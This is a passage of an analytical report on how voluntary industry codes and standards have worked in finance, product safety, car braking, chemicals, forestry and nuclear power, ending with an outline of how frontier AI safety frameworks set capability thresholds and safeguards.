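SEC chairman Christopher Cox ended the programme the day after the audit. He said that the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work" (SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008)). He argued that banks' freedom to leave whenever they liked weakened the SEC's authority. By then the SEC had no independent investment banks left to supervise. Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to a takeover, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

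Cox's explanation is only partly convincing. Leaving the programme or breaking its rules did not cause Bear's failure. The SEC had borrowed its capital standard from commercial banking, where supervision was compulsory, and commercial banks failed that year too. GAO (2009) found that many financial institutions had used risk models in ways that badly underestimated their risks. This suggests that the standards were poor. But a supervisor that a bank can dismiss may well avoid confrontation, which would help explain why SEC staff saw Bear's problems and did so little. The staff, however, denied lacking authority and said they had always believed they could make a bank raise capital or sell assets.

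Some critics think the programme made the banks riskier. Coffee (2009) told the Senate that it amounted to self-regulation, because the banks used their own models to decide how much they could safely borrow. *What Did the SEC Really Do in 2004?* (The Baseline Scenario, 2012) explains that the SEC changed how brokerages calculated their capital but left the permitted leverage ratio the same, so the popular claim that it abolished a strict limit on leverage is wrong. Cox replied to the criticism that the brokerages also had to hold at least $5 billion in liquid capital. The programme may have encouraged risk-taking, but nobody has shown how much.

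Cox (2008), in *Address to the Security Traders 12th Annual Washington Conference*, gave the best defence of the programme four months before he ended it. He pointed out that without it the banks would have had no group-wide supervisor. In 1999 Congress had created only a voluntary scheme. One investment bank, Lazard, had joined it, and the four largest were not eligible. The SEC's programme gave officials their first comprehensive view of risks in the banks' affiliates. When Bear ran out of money, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could immediately use the programme's capital and liquidity figures.

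This is a good answer if the banks would otherwise have had no supervisor, but the European rule gave them a strong reason to want one. If the SEC had not offered its programme, they might have asked Congress for a regulator with legal powers, or accepted a European regulator. Congress might have written an equally mild law, and a European regulator might have missed the same risks. Even so, the programme removed the banks' main reason to support a law, and four years later the SEC still had no legal power to supervise them as groups.

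### How FINRA regulates brokers

The SEC has overseen a much stronger form of self-regulation since the 1930s. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed brokers to form associations that would write rules for their members and enforce them under SEC supervision. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, wanted industry to do the daily work while government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". In 2007, the main association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). AI companies plan to model a self-regulatory body on FINRA.

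Brokers did not originally have to join, although members could not offer trade discounts to firms that stayed out. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all firms that trade securities with the public. A firm expelled by FINRA therefore usually goes out of business, whereas a chemical company expelled from Responsible Care could have kept operating. FINRA also inspects firms, fines them and bars individual brokers from the industry. In 2021 it ordered Robinhood, a share-trading app, to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation. The SEC must approve FINRA's rules, can change them and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA is therefore an example of co-regulation, even though its members fund it.

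SEC supervision has not always made the self-regulator enforce its rules. The SEC had overseen it for decades when, in 1994, two academic economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, first exposed a problem on the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers there hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. Two years later the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, which owned Nasdaq, had failed to enforce its rules against the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The SEC made it spend $100 million on better enforcement. A voluntary association would have had no regulator to force this change.

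The best evidence on individual brokers comes from Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, who studied about 1.2 million American financial advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found work in the industry within a year. The figures include complaints that firms settled without admitting fault, so not every case was proven. FINRA still let many repeat offenders keep their licences, even though the records were in its own public database. It has since gained the power to make firms with unusually bad records set money aside for customers they harm.

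A government agency would not necessarily have done better. The SEC regulates investment advisers directly, and around 2011 it examined only about 8% of them a year, while it and FINRA together examined more than half of brokerage firms. But frequent examinations are not necessarily good ones, and both regulators missed the huge frauds run by Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford despite repeated warnings. FINRA's main advantage may be money, because it can charge its members for inspections that Congress might not fund.

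### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

A broker that dislikes FINRA's rules cannot leave without giving up most of its business, but members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance could leave at any time. The United Nations helped launch the alliance in April 2021, when many governments and investors wanted banks to act on climate change. Members promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. The alliance started with 43 banks and grew to more than 140.

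The Net-Zero Banking Alliance soon came under political pressure in the United States. Texas restricted public business with financial firms it judged to be boycotting oil and gas companies. In 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks about their membership in the alliance. All six banks left between early December 2024 and early January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Large Canadian and Japanese banks followed.

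In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the rules. They dropped the requirement to align with 1.5°C and turned many of their obligations into guidance. Banks kept leaving, including HSBC, Barclays and UBS that summer. Triodos, a Dutch bank known for ethical lending, had already left because the new rules were too weak. In October 2025 members voted to end the alliance as a membership organisation. It closed immediately, but its guidance remained available to any bank.

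The alliance had the same weakness as the Amazon soy moratorium, which also collapsed when politicians began to punish companies for taking part. But the moratorium had protected forest, while the alliance seems to have had little effect. Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez used detailed euro-area lending records to compare banks with and without net-zero commitments. The committed banks did not cut lending to polluting industries any faster, and their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets. The alliance's closure therefore probably did little direct damage to the climate. Laws can also be weakened when politics changes, but a legislature has to vote to do it. EU banking rules that took effect in January 2026 still require banks to plan for the financial risks of climate change, although they do not make banks cut the emissions they finance.

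## How does a weak standard become a legal ceiling?

The derivatives dealers' framework and Germany's climate pledge affected later law because politicians chose to wait for results. A voluntary standard can also restrict later rules through the law itself. A statute may require a regulator to defer to the standard, or may protect companies that follow it from lawsuits and penalties. Courts may accept compliance as evidence that a company took reasonable care. A national legislature that copies the standard into law may bar states from requiring more.

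### Laws that make regulators defer

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most household products. Since 1981 it has had to defer to many of the standards that industry writes for them. The wording in the U.S. Code's *15 USC 2056* is that the commission "shall rely upon" a voluntary standard instead of writing its own when two conditions hold: following the standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk, and companies are likely to comply. The procedure in the U.S. Code applies these conditions throughout the making of a rule:

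1. When the commission starts work on a rule, it must invite people to submit an existing standard or a plan to write or improve one.
2. If a standard that someone develops in response meets both conditions, the commission must stop work on the rule and announce that it will rely on the standard.
3. If companies have already adopted a voluntary standard, the commission can issue a rule only if it finds that the standard is inadequate or that too few companies will comply. It must also choose the least burdensome requirement that adequately reduces the risk.

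Until 1990, the statute did not say that the voluntary standard had to exist already. Congress then required that a standards body have given the text final approval, and that the public have a chance to comment before the commission relies on it.

The word "adequately" creates the ceiling. Suppose a voluntary standard would prevent 60% of the injuries from a product and an affordable rule would prevent 90%. The commission cannot issue the rule if it considers 60% adequate. To find 60% inadequate, it needs evidence, and for a new product the injuries that would provide the best evidence may not have happened yet. The law does give industry a reason to write better standards, because a poor one will not block a rule if the commission can show that it is inadequate.

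In 2008 Congress began requiring the commission to write binding rules for cribs, bassinets and other durable products for young children. According to the U.S. Code, these rules must be "substantially the same as" the voluntary standard, or stricter if that would further reduce the risk of injury. The voluntary standard is therefore meant to be a minimum. Inclined sleepers for babies came under this law, but the industry's standard still came close to setting the upper limit.

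### Infant inclined sleepers

Fisher-Price launched the Rock 'n Play Sleeper in October 2009. It held a baby at a 30-degree angle, although paediatricians advised parents to put babies to sleep on their backs on a firm mattress. The company had no research showing that babies could safely sleep at an angle and had consulted only one doctor, who was not a paediatrician, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021).

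In 2010 the CPSC proposed limiting the incline of infant sleep products to five degrees. Fisher-Price objected that this would prohibit its sleeper. The commission then left inclined sleepers out of the rule and told the company that they belonged in a standard from ASTM International, a private standards body. A Fisher-Price engineer led the ASTM committee that wrote that standard.

ASTM published the standard in May 2015 and set the maximum angle at 30 degrees, the same as the Rock 'n Play's. CPSC officials told the House committee that ASTM had no written reason for this number. Early discussions had started from a 45-degree limit for car seats and allowed a safety margin. But paediatricians had warned since 2006 that it could be unsafe to leave babies asleep in car seats.

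In 2017 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) voted 5–0 to propose making the ASTM standard for infant inclined sleep products binding, with one small change (*Record of Commission Action*, 2017). It knew of 14 deaths in these products, and its staff thought the standard addressed the hazards. Consumer groups disagreed with the staff. In Consumer Reports' *Joint comments to CPSC on the safety of infant inclined sleep products*, they supported a binding rule but raised concerns about the entire class of products.

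By June 2019 the commission had received reports of another 59 deaths, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Infant Sleep Products* (2019). The angle may not have caused all of them. Eighteen reports described babies who were placed on their backs but suffocated after ending up in a dangerous position, and 28 were unclear or contradictory. The commission had paid $248,000 for a study of how babies move in these products, the first such research in the Rock 'n Play's nearly ten years on sale. The researchers concluded that none of the inclined products they tested were safe for sleep.

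Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million Rock 'n Plays in April 2019, days after learning that Consumer Reports was about to publish data on the deaths. The CPSC had sent Consumer Reports the data by mistake. Two other manufacturers, Kids II and Dorel, recalled their sleepers by the end of July. In November the commission proposed limiting the incline to 10 degrees instead of 30, and its final rule took effect in June 2022. Congress separately banned sleepers steeper than 10 degrees, effective November 2022. The CPSC has since published a statement linking the Rock 'n Play to more than 100 deaths.

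The ASTM standard was a ceiling in practice but not in law, because the CPSC had the legal power to propose a stricter limit in 2017. Officials started from the industry's number, and nobody had done the research that would have shown it was wrong. The more harmful decision probably came earlier, when the CPSC dropped its five-degree limit for these products and left them to a standard that did not yet exist. In 2011, Canada stopped Fisher-Price from marketing the product as a sleeper. The standard was not the only cause of the delay. Federal law also made it hard for the CPSC to name a dangerous product without the manufacturer's consent, which would have slowed public warnings even without the standard.

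The standard also gave other companies a reason not to check for themselves. Dorel told the House committee that it had not consulted any doctor or scientist about its sleepers because it relied on ASTM's expertise. After the recall, a Fisher-Price spokesperson said in a statement quoted by Good Morning America that the Rock 'n Play had met all applicable standards and pointed out that the CPSC had proposed to adopt the 30-degree limit as recently as 2017.

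### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a company from liability or penalty if it follows a named standard. Under a 2018 Ohio law, for example, a business has a defence against certain lawsuits over stolen data if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The recognised frameworks include a voluntary one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

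Legislators create safe harbours to persuade companies to adopt a standard, but the protection also reduces the reward for doing more. Suppose a further precaution would cost a company $2 million and save it $3 million in expected damages. Without a safe harbour, the company would take the precaution. If following the standard already protects the company from those damages, it has no financial reason to take the precaution.

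The harm depends on who controls the standard and how often it changes. In Ohio, when a framework's author revises it, businesses have a year to conform to the new version. The federal law on children's online privacy is stricter. Following an industry code counts as complying with the government's rule only if the Federal Trade Commission has approved the code as giving children at least as much protection as the rule does, so the code cannot lower the legal requirement.

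### Industry custom in court

A company can benefit from a weak standard even without a safe harbour. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and may look at what similar companies do to decide. A company that followed its industry's standard can cite its compliance as evidence of reasonable care.

*The T.J. Hooper*, decided by a federal appeals court in New York in 1932, set the classic limit on this defence. In March 1928 two tugs were towing barges of coal when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, while other tugs had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter. The owner argued that most tug companies did not supply radios, and only one line was known to do so. Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs unseaworthy. He wrote that an industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available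 devices", and that courts must make the final decision on what is required.

Hand also wrote that common practice is, in most cases, reasonable practice, so complying with a standard still helps a defendant, although it does not guarantee success. In medical cases, American courts have traditionally gone further and let the profession's customs define reasonable care.

A weak standard can help victims too, because a company that fails to meet even a low standard will find it hard to argue that it was careful. But it may hurt victims of companies that do comply. In *The T.J. Hooper*, one line's radios helped show that the precaution was practical. If every company in an industry agrees on a low standard and does no more, a victim has no such example to point to.

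### National laws that bar stricter state rules

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can specify which state rules a statute overrides, and courts can also strike down a state rule that conflicts with a federal one. A voluntary standard can override state rules only after Congress or an agency adopts it. Once a federal product safety standard is in force, states generally cannot set a different requirement for the same risk. If the CPSC had completed its 2017 proposal, a state would have needed the commission's permission to require a flatter sleep surface for babies.

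Congress copied a voluntary standard in 2008, when it made most of ASTM's toy safety standard binding within 180 days. This raised requirements unusually quickly, since even companies that had ignored the voluntary standard now had to obey it. The law also preempted state rules, although *15 USC 2056b* lets states ask for exemptions. The harm from preemption depends on whether states would have gone further, as California and Texas have with food dyes. Current American bills on AI involve the same trade-off between binding all companies and limiting what states can require.

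### The emergency braking pledge

Unlike the CPSC, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has no legal duty to rely on industry standards, but it chose to do so for automatic emergency braking. These systems use cameras or radar to detect an imminent crash and apply the brakes if the driver does not. In January 2016 three consumer groups petitioned NHTSA to require them in all new cars and other light vehicles. In March NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, announced that 20 carmakers with more than 99% of US sales had promised to fit the systems voluntarily.

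Safety groups had already objected to the negotiations. Claims Journal (2016) reported that minutes obtained by the Associated Press showed the deal would allow systems that slowed a car by as little as 5 mph. In the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Calls NHTSA-Auto Industry Secret Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Deal* (2016), Clarence Ditlow called the result "inadequate, unenforceable and expensive". He wanted a 40 mph test and complained that companies could keep selling automatic braking as an expensive option until 2022. He also said NHTSA had excluded safety advocates. It met several safety groups that January, but its list of them did not include his.

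NHTSA rejected the petition in January 2017 and cited the pledge as one of its reasons. The agency said that research and rulemaking often took six to ten years to reach all new vehicles, and that a detailed rule could hold back a technology that was still changing quickly (Federal Register, 2017). It left open the possibility of a later rule.

Carmakers kept their promise. About half of their new vehicles had automatic emergency braking in the year to August 2018, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) reports that 15 of the 20 companies had passed the 95% target by 2022. Stellantis, which owns Chrysler and Jeep, had equipped only 43% of its vehicles a year earlier. All 20 companies met the target for most vehicles by the end of 2023,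 and in 2026 they met the last target, which included heavier pickups and vans.

Congress required the federal rule in a 2021 infrastructure law, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024. The rule is much stricter than the pledge, as IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) shows.

| | 2016 pledge | 2024 federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for other vehicles | Slow by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid a crash at speeds up to 62 mph |
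| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and darkness |
| Vehicles covered | 95% of those each company makes | All new light vehicles |
| Original deadline | 2022 for most vehicles, 2025 for heavier ones | September 2029 |
| Penalty for failure | None | Recalls and fines |

A car travelling at 62 mph has about six times as much kinetic energy as the same car at 25 mph, although it is only about two and a half times as fast.

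The industry's trade association cited the pledge when it asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule, according to Traffic Technology Today's *NHTSA rejects Alliance for Automotive Innovation petition on AEB rule*. The agency made only limited changes, but on November 24, 2026 it proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA says 2025 models still struggle to avoid collisions at high speed and in poor light. It is also asking for comments on core parts of the rule. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the extension an "unnecessary delay" and notes that 90% of new cars already have some form of the technology.

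The best argument for the pledge is its speed. NHTSA's own estimate suggests that a rule begun in 2016 would have reached all new vehicles between 2022 and 2026, while the pledge reached nearly all of them by 2023. *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*, published by IIHS, which helped broker the deal, estimates that the pledge would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. Some companies would have fitted the brakes anyway to improve their safety ratings, but the sudden rise in fitted vehicles at Stellantis just before the deadline suggests that the pledge did influence slower companies.

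The critics are right that NHTSA used the pledge to justify not starting on a rule, and the first binding deadline may come 15 years after their petition. The pledge explains only part of that delay. NHTSA's recent tests suggest that cars could not have met a 62 mph requirement in 2016, so an early rule would have been less strict, perhaps close to Ditlow's 40 mph test. It would still have been stricter than the pledge, and the additional crashes it would have prevented are the main harm from waiting. The pledge did not become a ceiling, since Congress and NHTSA later went well beyond it. IIHS also kept making its ratings harder, and many cars now brake much better than the pledge requires.

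### Drafting a minimum

In a 1990 law on automatic garage doors, which can trap and kill children, Congress adopted an industry standard without turning it into a ceiling. It made the standard of Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organisation, binding, but let states keep rules that protected people at least as well, except on labelling. It also left liability under other laws unchanged. Congress gave Underwriters Laboratories until June 1992 to require a second safety feature against trapping. If Underwriters Laboratories missed that date, the Consumer Product Safety Commission had to write the requirement itself by the end of October.

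A law can protect stricter state rules by saying that its standard is a minimum, and protect people's right to sue by saying that compliance is no defence. Legislators need to write both clauses carefully, because courts can read them narrowly. The federal law on vehicle safety says that meeting a federal standard does not exempt a company from liability. But in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled five to four against a lawsuit over a car without an airbag. The government had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, and the majority held that the lawsuit would conflict with that choice. In 2011 the court allowed a similar lawsuit over a seat belt because giving carmakers a choice had not been an important aim of the rule in that case. A careful drafter would therefore add that giving companies a choice of methods does not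 protect them from stricter state rules or from lawsuits.

Advocates can ask for similar wording in a voluntary code, such as "These are minimum requirements. Compliance is not a defence to any legal claim, and signatories will not cite this code as a reason to oppose stricter rules." The clause cannot bind a court or a legislature, but opponents could quote it whenever a signatory argued that the code was enough.

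## What makes a weak code grow stronger?

A clause saying that a code is only a minimum leaves room for stricter rules, but someone still has to push for them. That pressure has come from members, their customers, competing labels and regulators. The most successful example, the American nuclear industry's system of inspections, also depended on the fact that an accident at one company could have ruined all the others, which is true of few industries.

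### Companies that want their rivals bound

A company that follows a code pays for precautions that competitors can skip. Suppose it spends $10 a tonne and a rival spends nothing. A law that copied the code would remove this disadvantage at no extra cost to the company. A law requiring precautions that cost $25 a tonne would also remove it, but cost the company another $15 a tonne. Companies that already comply are therefore useful allies for advocates who want to make a code compulsory, but they are likely to oppose anything much stricter.

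For example, Lyon (2003), in *'Green' Firms Bearing Gifts*, mentions the Organic Trade Association's long and eventually successful campaign for federal organic standards. Companies may also turn to government because they can't bind outsiders themselves. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, points out that an association can expel a member, but antitrust law stops its members from punishing a company that never joined. He adds that some antitrust experts suspect leading companies of using standards to drive out cheaper rivals. An industry's support for a law is therefore weak evidence that the law would protect the public.

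### The chemical distributors' code

Companies can also impose rules on the businesses they trade with. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, describes how this happened to the distributors that store and deliver chemicals. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors' safety and environmental practices, so a distributor might face a different audit from every supplier. In 1991 the distributors' trade association created its own code, which it then tightened in stages:

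1. From 1992 members had to assess themselves. The association suspended several companies that missed the first deadline.
2. From October 1994 members had to send their environmental policies to Underwriters Laboratories for checking. Three companies refused and lost their membership.
3. In May 1998 the association voted to require on-site audits by an outside firm. It expelled nine companies that refused them.

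Eighteen manufacturers later paid for a tougher, optional audit of distributors that handled especially hazardous chemicals. The ordinary audit checked whether a distributor had procedures for tasks such as unloading a truck, while the new one examined how workers actually did them.

Responsible Care did little about its members' own pollution, but it made them strict with other companies. Nash explains that a manufacturer can stop dealing with a careless distributor, whereas a trade association is reluctant to lose members because it depends on their fees. She had no data on whether distributors spilled fewer chemicals as a result, so the case shows only that the rules became stricter.

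Expelling members may also change which companies join. In 2003, Lenox and Nash compared four trade association codes using a sample of more than 4,000 American companies in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. At least one code tended to attract companies that polluted more than those that stayed out, while another attracted cleaner companies. According to Lenox, the codes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. A polluter that joins a code without sanctions improves its reputation with little effort, but it has less to gain from a code that might expel it.

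Although the finding about who joined is based on thousands of companies, the explanation comes from comparing only four codes. These codes covered different industries and made different demands, so expulsion may not explain why their results differed.

### Who gets to see the results?

Data collected under a code can make it easier to write a law, as the European carmakers' CO2 pledge and California's leafy greens agreement showed. But the results of most codes are private. When Nash surveyed American trade associations' environmental codes, none required members to publish the results of outside audits. The figures that exposed Responsible Care's poor record came from the Toxics Release Inventory, to which factories had to report by law. Advocates who hope that a code will produce evidence for a later law should therefore insist that it require members to publish their results.

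### Competing forest labels

In 1992, governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Environmental groups responded by promoting labels for wood from well-managed forests, mainly the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) label, as Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007) recount in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* In 1994, the American Forest & Paper Association launched a more industry-friendly alternative, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI).

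Competition between labels could raise or lower standards. Landowners may choose whichever label is cheaper, but campaigners can persuade large buyers to insist on the stricter one, which forces the weaker label to improve or lose customers. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott tested this in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (2020) by comparing the two labels' American rules on 48 issues from 2008 to 2016.

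Both labels added specific, mandatory requirements, but FSC added more, so the gap between them grew. FSC's additions were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of SFI's may have benefited them. SFI often addressed the same subjects as FSC without requiring the same commitments. For example, FSC prohibited landowners from converting forest to other uses except in limited areas with clear conservation benefits, while SFI had no specific policy. On Indigenous peoples' rights, FSC required free, prior and informed consent, while SFI required a written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect those rights.

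The upward competition therefore stalled where it became expensive. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from competition. Both labels began to cover carbon emissions in 2010, but Judge-Lord and colleagues could not tell whether one was reacting to the other or both to something else. They compared written rules, not audits or the condition of forests, so a label could have tightened its rules without much change in the forests themselves.

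Even so, a label can become hard to avoid without being required by law. Forest certification covers about a third of commercially harvested timberland in the United States. Meidinger (2006), in *The Administrative Law of Global Private-Public Regulation*, describes it as voluntary in name but increasingly mandatory in practice.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, on the recommendation of President Carter's commission on the accident. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) gives the fullest account of how INPO worked, and *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) uses that account to examine whether banks could copy INPO.

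INPO sends teams to inspect every American nuclear plant. By the time of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The teams, which include staff from other utilities, assess how well employees know and do their jobs, the condition of the equipment, the quality of procedures and the effectiveness of management. INPO then briefs the company's chief executive in front of the company's other managers.

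Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that chief executives must also attend a meeting on the results. One executive told Rees that, behind closed doors, INPO's president showed each utility's name and latest grade, from one (best) to five (worst). Utilities graded one received praise and a plaque, while those graded four or five had their problems discussed frankly. The executive called this "management by embarrassment". A bad grade could also cost a utility money, because the industry's collective insurer considered the grades when it set premiums, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

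INPO was less blunt at first. It sent its reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame the worst performers. Rees read dozens of them and found that INPO was "pulling their punches", because chief executives worried about what candid written criticism might lead to. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, who later ran INPO, said the change led to more open discussion of problems.

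Secrecy made INPO's inspections tougher, but it also kept the findings from outsiders who might have used them to demand stricter rules. That matters less in an industry with a separate public regulator. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) conducts its own inspections and can order a plant to close. INPO has no legal power to do so, although it has persuaded companies to shut plants or delay starting them.

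INPO's supporters often cite the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania as proof that INPO could enforce its recommendations. INPO's inspectors found that the plant's managers would not enforce proper standards, and a year later they found serious problems again. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive of Philadelphia Electric, which owned the plant, and met him privately, but another inspection still found many problems. INPO then formed a panel of industry figures, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms.

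But before those managers left, the NRC had ordered the plant to shut in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. When INPO's panel criticised the company, it was already losing money on the idle plant. Peach Bottom is therefore better evidence that peer pressure works when a regulator backs it than that it works alone.

### Did INPO make nuclear plants safer?

The United States has had no major nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, but such accidents are so rare that decades without one could be partly luck. Researchers therefore also look at smaller failures. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study by David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, which found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown had been falling at each plant since it opened and fell faster after Three Mile Island. The risk fell most at the plants where it had been highest, as one would expect if INPO put pressure on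 the worst performers. However, plants that had just been unlucky would also have tended to improve.

Other measures improved too. American reactors produced less than 50% of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. INPO's own index of safety and performance nearly doubled between 1995 and 2004. But high output is partly a commercial achievement, and owners had growing financial reasons to pursue it. Some state regulators and new electricity markets began to reward plants for running more of the time. The number of companies operating plants also fell from 45 in 1995 to about 25 in 2012, which spread the methods of experienced operators. The NRC also changed its oversight after Three Mile Island.

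Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so no one can compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for Responsible Care. INPO probably contributed to the improvement, since it inspected every plant and had ways of putting pressure on the worst, but nobody has measured how much. It has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurised water. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage in years of inspections.

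### Why INPO is hard to copy

After Three Mile Island, Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other nuclear executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Electricity can come from other sources, so another accident might have led the government to close every nuclear plant. The law also made companies share the cost of an accident. Most of the money to compensate victims comes from premiums that reactor owners pay only after an accident, whether at their own plant or someone else's. In 2002 this system provided about $9 billion of cover for each accident, according to the U.S. *Senate Hearing 107-666*.

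Bankers had less reason than nuclear utilities to police each other. Taylor and Wolak argue that because the economy cannot do without banks, a public backlash does the whole industry only limited harm. Taking risks could also make a bank very rich, whereas regulators limited what nuclear utilities could earn. That limit has weakened where plants sell into wholesale markets. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that costs $15 per megawatt-hour to run earns about $40,000 an hour above its running costs at a typical price of $55. At the $3,000 that Texas prices reached in the summer of 2011, it would earn almost $3 million an hour, and its owner would be tempted to postpone a safety shutdown.

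The oil industry looked like a better candidate. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill concluded that the whole industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depended on its worst performers (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear power a leader in safety*). William Reilly, the commission's co-chair, wanted a body like INPO "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority" (Insurance Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010). In 2011 the industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety, but placed it within the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group. INPO deals only with nuclear safety and has resisted calls to take on other issues.

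### When do companies keep their promises?

The best evidence on how regulators affect self-policing comes from *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010), a study of American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under an Environmental Protection Agency policy, a facility could get lower penalties by reporting its own violations and committing to police itself. Short and Toffel used statistical models to test whether facilities that made this commitment then complied better, and how the enforcement around them affected the result.

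Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators heavily monitored them and their competitors, and if they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Short and Toffel think that such threats can undermine managers' sense that they ought to comply. A simpler explanation is that a company facing an immediate threat will promise whatever makes it go away.

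This complicates the bargaining models, in which a stronger threat produces a better agreement. A threat may get companies to promise more, but regular inspection seems to do more to make them keep those promises. Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie, however, suggest in *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?* that self-regulation works best alongside a credible threat of government rules. They base this on industries such as films, video games and airline reservation systems, but describe their sample as small and exploratory.

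Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Together with Lenox and Nash's results, this suggests that a code without sanctions can attract the companies with the worst records and then rely on their promises. But the facilities had promised to obey an existing law. Companies might behave differently when a code requires more than the law does, because inspectors can't enforce the extra requirements.

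### Conditions for a ratchet

These studies suggest six conditions that help a code grow stronger or make companies follow it. The evidence for them varies widely.

| Condition | Evidence | How strong is it? |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator regularly inspects members and their competitors | Short and Toffel on the Clean Air Act | Measured comparison of many facilities |
| The code expels members that break its rules | Lenox and Nash on four trade codes | Measured for who joins, but only four codes |
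| A stricter label competes for the same buyers | Judge-Lord and colleagues on FSC and SFI | Measured changes in written rules, but only one pair of labels |
| Trading partners can refuse to deal with companies that fail | Nash on chemical distributors | Single case |
| One company's failure threatens all the others | Rees on INPO | Single case |
| Companies that comply would gain from binding their rivals | Lyon on organic food | Single case |

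Regular inspection is the best-supported way to strengthen a weak code, and it requires a regulator with legal powers. INPO, the nuclear power industry's self-regulator, had the NRC behind it, and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, has the SEC. So an industry that adopts a code to avoid getting a regulator is trying to avoid the oversight most likely to make the code work.

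## What do voluntary AI frameworks require, and have companies kept them?

When Anthropic published the first frontier AI framework in September 2023, no American regulator had specific powers over AI models, as the NRC has over nuclear plants and the SEC has over securities. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and rates voluntary company commitments the weakest in design, although they are the main check on the most capable models. That is one person's rating, but companies' records give it some support. Companies have kept many promises that outsiders can check, and at least one has held back a model that failed the company's own tests. But they have also loosened some of their most demanding promises.

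### How a frontier AI framework works

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of these frameworks in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one. Most frameworks work in roughly the same way:

1. The company sets capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. A typical threshold is the ability to give someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon.
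2. The company tests new models for these abilities before release, and sometimes during training.
3. If a model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards. Some prevent misuse, such as filters that block answers about weapons. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because a thief who copied them could run the model without filters.
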